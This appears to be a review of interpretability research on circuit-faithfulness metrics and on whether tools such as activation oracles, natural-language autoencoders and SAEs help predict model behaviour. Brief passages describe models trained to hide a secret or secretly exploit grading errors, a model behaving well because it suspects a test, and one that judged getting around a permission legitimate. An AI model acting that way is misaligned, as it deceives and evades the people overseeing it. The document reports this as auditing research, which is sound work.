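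Nikankin and colleagues changed how edges are selected after scoring. They noticed that some edges appear helpful on one sample of sentences and harmful on another, so they scored the edges on many resamples of the training data and discarded those whose scores kept changing sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for helpful edges and replaced the greedy search with integer programming, a standard way to find the best combination under constraints.

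The benefit of this filtering is hard to judge from the published tables. Arad and colleagues say that all their scores come from MIB's private test set, but the older methods' scores are identical to MIB's public-set results. On IOI, *MIB* reports these private-set CPRs for integrated gradients at the input: 1.89 on GPT-2, 1.73 on Qwen, 3.03 on Gemma and 2.04 on Llama. With edge filtering, the scores were 1.89, 1.71, 3.01 and 2.39, so filtering raised the score only on Llama. The hybrid ensemble is still ahead when the older methods' private-set scores are used.

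CMD hardly changed for IOI, where it was already close to 0. On the colour questions, the hybrid lowered it from 0.05 to 0.04 on Qwen, while edge filtering had a poor 0.45 on Llama. A third method, which scores whole paths instead of edges, did well on GPT-2 but had a CMD of 0.57 on Qwen. Nobody compared running times, so the lead of a method that averages four others may come partly from extra computation.

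### Models with a known circuit

Faithfulness doesn't measure whether a method found the edges the model uses, so Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer to do IOI with a known circuit, as Gupta and colleagues had done for InterpBench. Of InterpBench's 86 models, 85 are based on short programs and one does a simplified version of IOI.

Training rewards a model for giving the right answers, for changing its answer as the program would when researchers swap a value inside the intended circuit, and for keeping its answer the same when they swap a value outside it. Without the last requirement, a model could meet the other two even if components outside the circuit influenced its answers. Gupta and colleagues kept training the models until they passed every swap in the validation data.

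The known circuits still depend on the type of intervention. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of components outside these circuits with average values had no effect, but replacing some of them with zero did. An outside component can supply a constant that the rest of the model relies on, and the training doesn't prevent this.

In MIB, the score is the AUROC for telling the true circuit's edges from all the others. Integrated gradients at every layer did best, with 0.81. Exact edge patching scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores, even though it measures the effect that the other methods estimate.

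Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching scored low because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because it tests each edge separately. If two heads both pass on the repeated name, replacing either one may change nothing because the other still works, so both look unimportant. But attribution patching also treats edges separately, and it scored 0.73. Missing information alone also wouldn't explain a score well below 0.5, which means the method tended to rank the true edges last. Ranking by signed scores could do this if many true edges had negative effects, but Mueller and colleagues don't report checking this.

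Exact interventions can do well at this. On InterpBench's 16 main models, Gupta and colleagues got the best results from ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which also uses exact patching but removes edges one at a time as it works backwards through the model. Integrated gradients did about equally well. Plain attribution patching did poorly, perhaps because the models' gradients were very small after so much training.

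Methods also rank differently when they are scored against the known circuit than when they are scored on faithfulness. Information flow routes and the input version of integrated gradients both had an AUROC of 0.71, although their CMDs for IOI on GPT-2 were 0.42 and 0.03. Attribution patching had a better AUROC with average values than with counterfactual ones (0.78 against 0.73), but its CMD results were the reverse. These AUROCs come from one small model, and random scores got 0.44 when they should average 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Still, the disagreement is a reason to doubt that the method with the best CMD is also the best at finding the right edges.

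### The replacement helps define the task

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices behind any faithfulness score in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, including whether to replace nodes or edges, what values to put in, and at which tokens. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices. The hand-made IOI circuit originally scored 87%, but under other reasonable choices its score went above 100% or below 0%.

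The order of averaging also affects the score. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit prefers it by 3 and 1. Averaging the differences before dividing gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. On IOI, Miller and colleagues likewise got much higher scores from averaging percentages. They also found large differences between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be good even when the circuit behaves quite unlike the model on many sentences.

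They argue that some of these choices change what is being tested. Replacing a component's output with zero removes everything it contributes, including the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with an average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only what distinguishes one sentence from another. To pass with zeros, a circuit must include the components that make the model write a name at all, whereas with averages it needs only those that make the model choose "Mary".

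The same thing happens in a transformer compiled from a program, where the correct circuit is known. The model computes what share of the characters so far are x's, and one of its edges carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so swapping in values from another input preserves the edge's information, and the circuit doesn't need the edge. Replacing the values with zeros removes that information, so the circuit then needs the edge. Earlier researchers had judged methods that search with swapped values against the circuit for zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit for swapped values instead, all three methods they tested found the correct circuit perfectly in both this model and a second compiled one.

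MIB deals with this by using the same counterfactual inputs and metric for every method. This makes the comparison fair, but a CMD of 0.03 still applies only to one way of removing the rest of the model.

Studies outside the benchmark still measure faithfulness in their own ways. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which traces how models distinguish living things from objects, keeps the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness. It starts from the altered sentence and restores the original sentence's values inside the circuit. Miller and colleagues warn that this lets information from the original sentence pass through edges outside the circuit. The study also calculates percentages before averaging, which gave higher scores in Miller and colleagues' tests than averaging first, so its 85% isn't comparable with 0.85 in MIB.

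Circuits can also depend on the choice of sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used attribution patching to find IOI circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of −0.62 on sentences with three. Part of the problem was a poor choice of edges, because the circuit scored only 0.07 even on the two-person sentences, where a circuit found on sentences with filler text scored 0.33.

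### Stricter tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, defined three statistical tests that a circuit should pass. Equivalence requires that the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. Independence requires that the performance of the model without the circuit is unrelated to the full model's performance. Minimality requires that removing any edge of the circuit has a larger effect than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

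| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence, small model | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation, small model | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

In the last task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the circuit for this task, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, with little change in faithfulness.

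A circuit can fail these strict tests and still be informative. The IOI and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues conclude that the circuits are far from random but fall short of the ideal. They also found that damage from removing a circuit is an unreliable measure. On these two tasks, replacing the entire model's values with those from altered sentences did less harm than replacing only the circuit's values.

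Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness can at least identify the better of two circuits of the same size. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the model's. They considered a circuit better if its answer matched the model's more often on new prompts when signals from other prompts replaced everything outside the circuit. (For the task of choosing a later year, they counted correct answers instead.) They compared pairs of circuits found by the same method on four tasks in ordinary language models. The worse circuit scored as more faithful in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

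Ranking circuits by faithfulness was still much more accurate than chance, and when the ranking was wrong, the worse circuit was behind by only one to two percentage points on average. The results were much worse with zeros as replacement values. When Geng and colleagues made variants of the year circuit by exchanging some of its edges and measured faithfulness with zeros, the worse variant scored higher in 53.4% of pairs, and in those pairs it was behind by 25.5 points on average.

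They attribute the mistakes to what they call context distortion. The circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and the test replaces those signals. A circuit may score well because it tolerates the replacements rather than because the model relies on it. To check this explanation, they took 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking when restored, and the correction also held on new prompts. They tried up to 50 sets per pair, so it isn't surprising that many pairs had one that worked. Their standard for deciding which circuit is better also relies on replaced signals, so it may suffer from the same distortion.

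The published circuits performed unevenly in the same experiments. By this standard, the IOI circuit gave the model's answer on 99% of new prompts, but the circuit for Python documentation did so on only 34%. To address such problems, the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports several measures for each circuit, including how well it works alone, whether it changes the answer when patched in, and whether the search finds it again on resampled data.

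### Several circuits that work equally well

More than one circuit in a network can pass every faithfulness test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different circuits inside it reproduced its answers without error.

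Each of these circuits also had several valid interpretations. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first". These use different intermediate steps, and the neurons' values may be consistent with both. Méloux and colleagues also began with an algorithm and used interchange interventions to look for it in the network. They found that more than one algorithm fitted the network perfectly, and that the same algorithm fitted in several places.

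XOR has only four inputs, so wrong circuits have few chances to fail. A language task with thousands of sentences should rule out more of them, but large models also have more room for duplicate circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence of backup heads, which contribute more when researchers disable the usual ones, and of parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B that all write the answer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) distinguishes ordinary non-uniqueness, where two faithful circuits merely differ, from a strong form, where they overlap little. The strong form is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know which parts of a model to monitor or edit.

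More detailed interventions can sometimes show which of several faithful circuits is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two components, A and B, each copy the input, and either one is enough to produce the output. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between {A} and {B}, and both are wrong because the model uses both components. But if researchers set B to 1 while the input is 0, the model's output changes to 1, which the circuit {A} can't predict. Only {A, B} correctly predicts the effects of all such interventions on single components.

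Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. If the aim is to predict or control the model, any circuit that does this on new inputs may be good enough. But someone who wants to be sure that a model has no second route to a harmful answer needs to know that the circuit includes everything relevant. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure this only in the model whose circuit they know.

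Finding the right edges also doesn't show what the components do. A researcher may know that the model needs a particular head for IOI without knowing that it tracks the repeated name. The agents in Khan and colleagues' test received a list of the components that mattered, and even the better agents assigned the wrong role to about a quarter of the components. RAVEL has the opposite gap, since a method can isolate a city's continent without showing which components retrieved it or how. Mueller and colleagues suggest that splitting MLPs into sparse features first might lead to better circuits, but they note that the output of DAS, the best method on their other track, can't go directly into a circuit.

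## Testing whether interpretability tools help predict a model's behaviour

A tool can describe a model's activations correctly without helping anyone predict what the model will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave three interpretability tools to an agent that had to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. None of the tools made its predictions better than those of an agent that only read the conversation.

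The test is based on counterfactual simulatability, which Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) define in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* as how well an explanation lets people infer a model's output on related inputs. Researchers can measure it without ground truth about the model's internals, because they can change the prompt and observe the output.

### From an odd answer to a test question

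In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script with a function for random whole numbers:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here random is at least 0 and less than 1, and floor rounds down, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and its range was wrong in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers' software renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the range was wrong in only 1 of 30 answers. The original names apparently led Gemma to treat "max" as the upper limit.

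A pipeline called CHIVE found thousands of such cases. For the evaluation, it ran each model 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 read the answers and picked unexpected behaviours that occurred at least 30% of the time. It then tested each one with about 10 to 15 changes to the prompt. After each change, the model under study answered another 30 times, and a second model counted how often the behaviour occurred.

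Every test question describes a behaviour and a change to the prompt, and claims that the change would shift the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the measured shift was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They left out everything in between, because with 30 answers per prompt a shift near 30 points could easily fall on the wrong side by chance. Applied to the animation script, the rules give:

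| Change to the prompt | Wrong answers, before and after | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 87% → 3% | true |
| Remove all the other code | 87% → 93% | false |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 87% → 73% | false |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 87% → 57% | left out |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 87% → 43% | left out |

The false claims are hard to recognise as false because Opus had selected each of those changes as worth testing. Karvonen and colleagues also removed claims with a vague cause, a result they couldn't reproduce or several changes made at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about the smaller Qwen3-8B. The predictor gives each claim a probability of being true, and its score is the AUROC of these probabilities.

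### Three ways to read activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add each activation vector v to the oracle's own hidden vector h at a placeholder token, scaled to the same length:

new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracle then receives an ordinary question, such as whether the text has a positive tone. Its training includes predicting the words that come before or after the activations.

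A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations without being asked questions about them. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about details, which the NLA often made up. A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a plausible description. The forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an NLA whose training began with implausible statements rebuilt activations almost as well as other NLAs, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

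The third tool, an SAE, returned the 15 most active features for each token the predictor queried, along with their automatically written descriptions from Neuronpedia.

The predictor could make up to five calls to its tool, and one call to the NLA or SAE could cover 32 tokens. It could read activations but not change them, because by steering or patching the model it would come close to running the experiment whose outcome it had to predict. The results therefore provide no evidence about the interventions used in RAVEL or MIB.

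Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because they had helped in auditing games, where an investigator looks for a trait that researchers have trained into a model and taught it to hide. In one game, the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested agents on a model that secretly exploits errors in the system that grades its answers. Agents with an NLA could discover this without seeing the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in that game, though they had in an earlier version where the SAE was trained on the same data as the model.

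### No tool beat reading the transcript

The table shows the AUROC on the claims about Gemma for three different predictors.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

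The tools changed Opus's and GPT-5.5's predictions very little, but the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's much worse. The tools didn't help on Qwen3-8B either, even when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. They also didn't help on the full set of 4,433 claims about Gemma, so the filtering doesn't explain the result.

Five calls were probably enough. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed two or ten calls, or changed the number of tokens per call, the AUROC stayed within about 0.01 of the transcript-only score. On short transcripts, they also gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token at once, which didn't help either.

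The predictors may have used the tools badly, and Gemini evidently did. But Karvonen and colleagues tried many prompts by hand and had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, without finding any that helped. Opus did respond to the tools. With the NLA, Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four in five of these changes were towards "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, an overall loss of about two points. If the NLA had only made Opus more cautious, the AUROC would have stayed the same, since it depends only on how the claims rank. A tool that gave Opus useful new information should have raised the AUROC.

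The NLA's descriptions helped Opus predict Gemma's behaviour in some cases and misled it in others. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and Opus had to predict whether it would still do so without the surrounding code. The descriptions kept mentioning compiler optimisation and never the surrounding code, so Opus correctly predicted that Gemma would repeat the mistake. In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't change Gemma's answer.

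### True but redundant

Most of the information from the tools was already in the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model check the NLA's output for 479 true claims. For only three of them, it found an explicit statement that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Weaker clues in favour of the claim appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These clues alone had an AUROC of 0.60, but adding them to the predictions from the transcript raised the AUROC of those predictions by only 0.001.

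A tool can therefore report true facts about activations and still fail the test. An accurate description of an SAE feature that activates on parameter names could get a perfect detection or fuzzing score. But the parameter names are already in the predictor's input, and the description doesn't show whether they caused the mistake.

Earlier work had found similar overlap between activations and text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested methods that turn activations into words, with questions such as which currency a country uses. The best method averaged 0.64 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.61 on Ministral 8B, while the same models scored 0.64 and 0.68 when they read the original text. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* compared a model's activations on identical words when its problem was complete and when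 key information was missing. The oracle gave the same answer about missing information in 53 of 54 cases.

Better training may reduce this problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes better conversational data and activations from several layers, among other changes. However, Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for Qwen3-8B on some similar additional data, and these did no better on their test than the original.

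The transcript doesn't seem to contain everything needed for prediction, since an AUROC of 0.81 is far from perfect. Nobody knows how high a predictor could score, because some effects may be impossible to foresee without running the experiment. But there is evidence of some room to improve. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on tens of thousands of claims about the models' own behaviour. The trained models beat Opus by 0.015 and 0.033 respectively on the unfiltered claims, but only matched it on the filtered ones.

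This gain probably doesn't come from a model's special access to its own internals. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true in reverse. Li, Guo and colleagues had concluded that models have such access, but they tested narrower tasks.

### Why finetuned models are easier

Karvonen and colleagues think the tools did better in auditing games because finetuning a model on a narrow trait leaves something unusual in its activations. If a model has a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for a concept that is active but appears nowhere in the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, the cause is usually in the prompt, along with many other possible causes. The earlier test of oracles fits this explanation. The oracle missed most of what the researchers asked about, but it could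 detect a weak steering vector before the vector visibly changed the text.

Success on finetuned models may therefore not carry over to ordinary ones. The same caution applies to a newer paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which reports that individual neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

It is unclear whether a better tool could find the missing causal link in activations. Activations on one prompt show what the model represented, but the cause of an answer also depends on what the model would have done with a different prompt. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding the link may require access to the model's weights or circuits. They also consider it possible that the link is in the activations and current tools fail to extract it.

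### How much the result matters

A high score on this test has no practical value in itself, because anyone who can run the model can try the changed prompt. Karvonen and colleagues use the test as a stand-in for questions that can't be checked by running the model. Anthropic, where three of the four authors work, uses similar tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. It sometimes states there what a model believed, for example that it saw getting around a permission as legitimate. In a post accompanying the study, Karvonen and colleagues note that this is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permission had it believed otherwise. They recommend treating causal claims from these tools as "suggestive evidence" and stating which findings were already visible in the transcript.

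In a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, co-author Samuel Marks called CHIVE a fair test and said the result lowered his opinion of the tools. But he expects interpretability to be most useful where changing the prompt doesn't work. For example, a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested, and it is hard to build a convincing scenario in which the model could cause serious harm. CHIVE can't include such cases because every cause in its data is something a researcher could edit.

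This is a good reason not to generalise too far, but it doesn't show that the tools work better in those cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer some evidence that the tools can. When they made test prompts more realistic, their NLA's output referred to testing less often, even when the model never wrote that it suspected a test. This suggests that the NLA can detect suspicion, but not that the suspicion caused the good behaviour.

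A reader of the forum post asked whether the tools mostly suggested wrong causes or missed the right ones. The shift towards "no effect" suggests missed causes, at least for the NLA. The reader also suggested that many of the behaviours may be habits learned from the training data, with little internal reasoning for a tool to find.

Another defence is that researchers use these tools to come up with hypotheses, which they then check in other ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training data. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours from that work to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. For every behaviour, both models named the published cause within their first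 three guesses at least 60% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, if a language model can list plausible causes this easily, the harder job is deciding which is right, and the test measures that.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post that predates the study, objects to this kind of comparison in general. It argues that interpretability has drawbacks that black-box methods don't, so judging it against them rewards whatever improves the metric rather than work that leads to understanding. This is a fair objection to using such a test to decide which research to fund. It is weaker when someone presents a tool's output as evidence of why a model acted, because readers then need to know what the tool revealed beyond what was in the transcript.

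Transcripts may also become less useful for predicting a model's behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The models in the CHIVE study are smaller and older, so its results might not hold for a model that writes out less of its reasoning.
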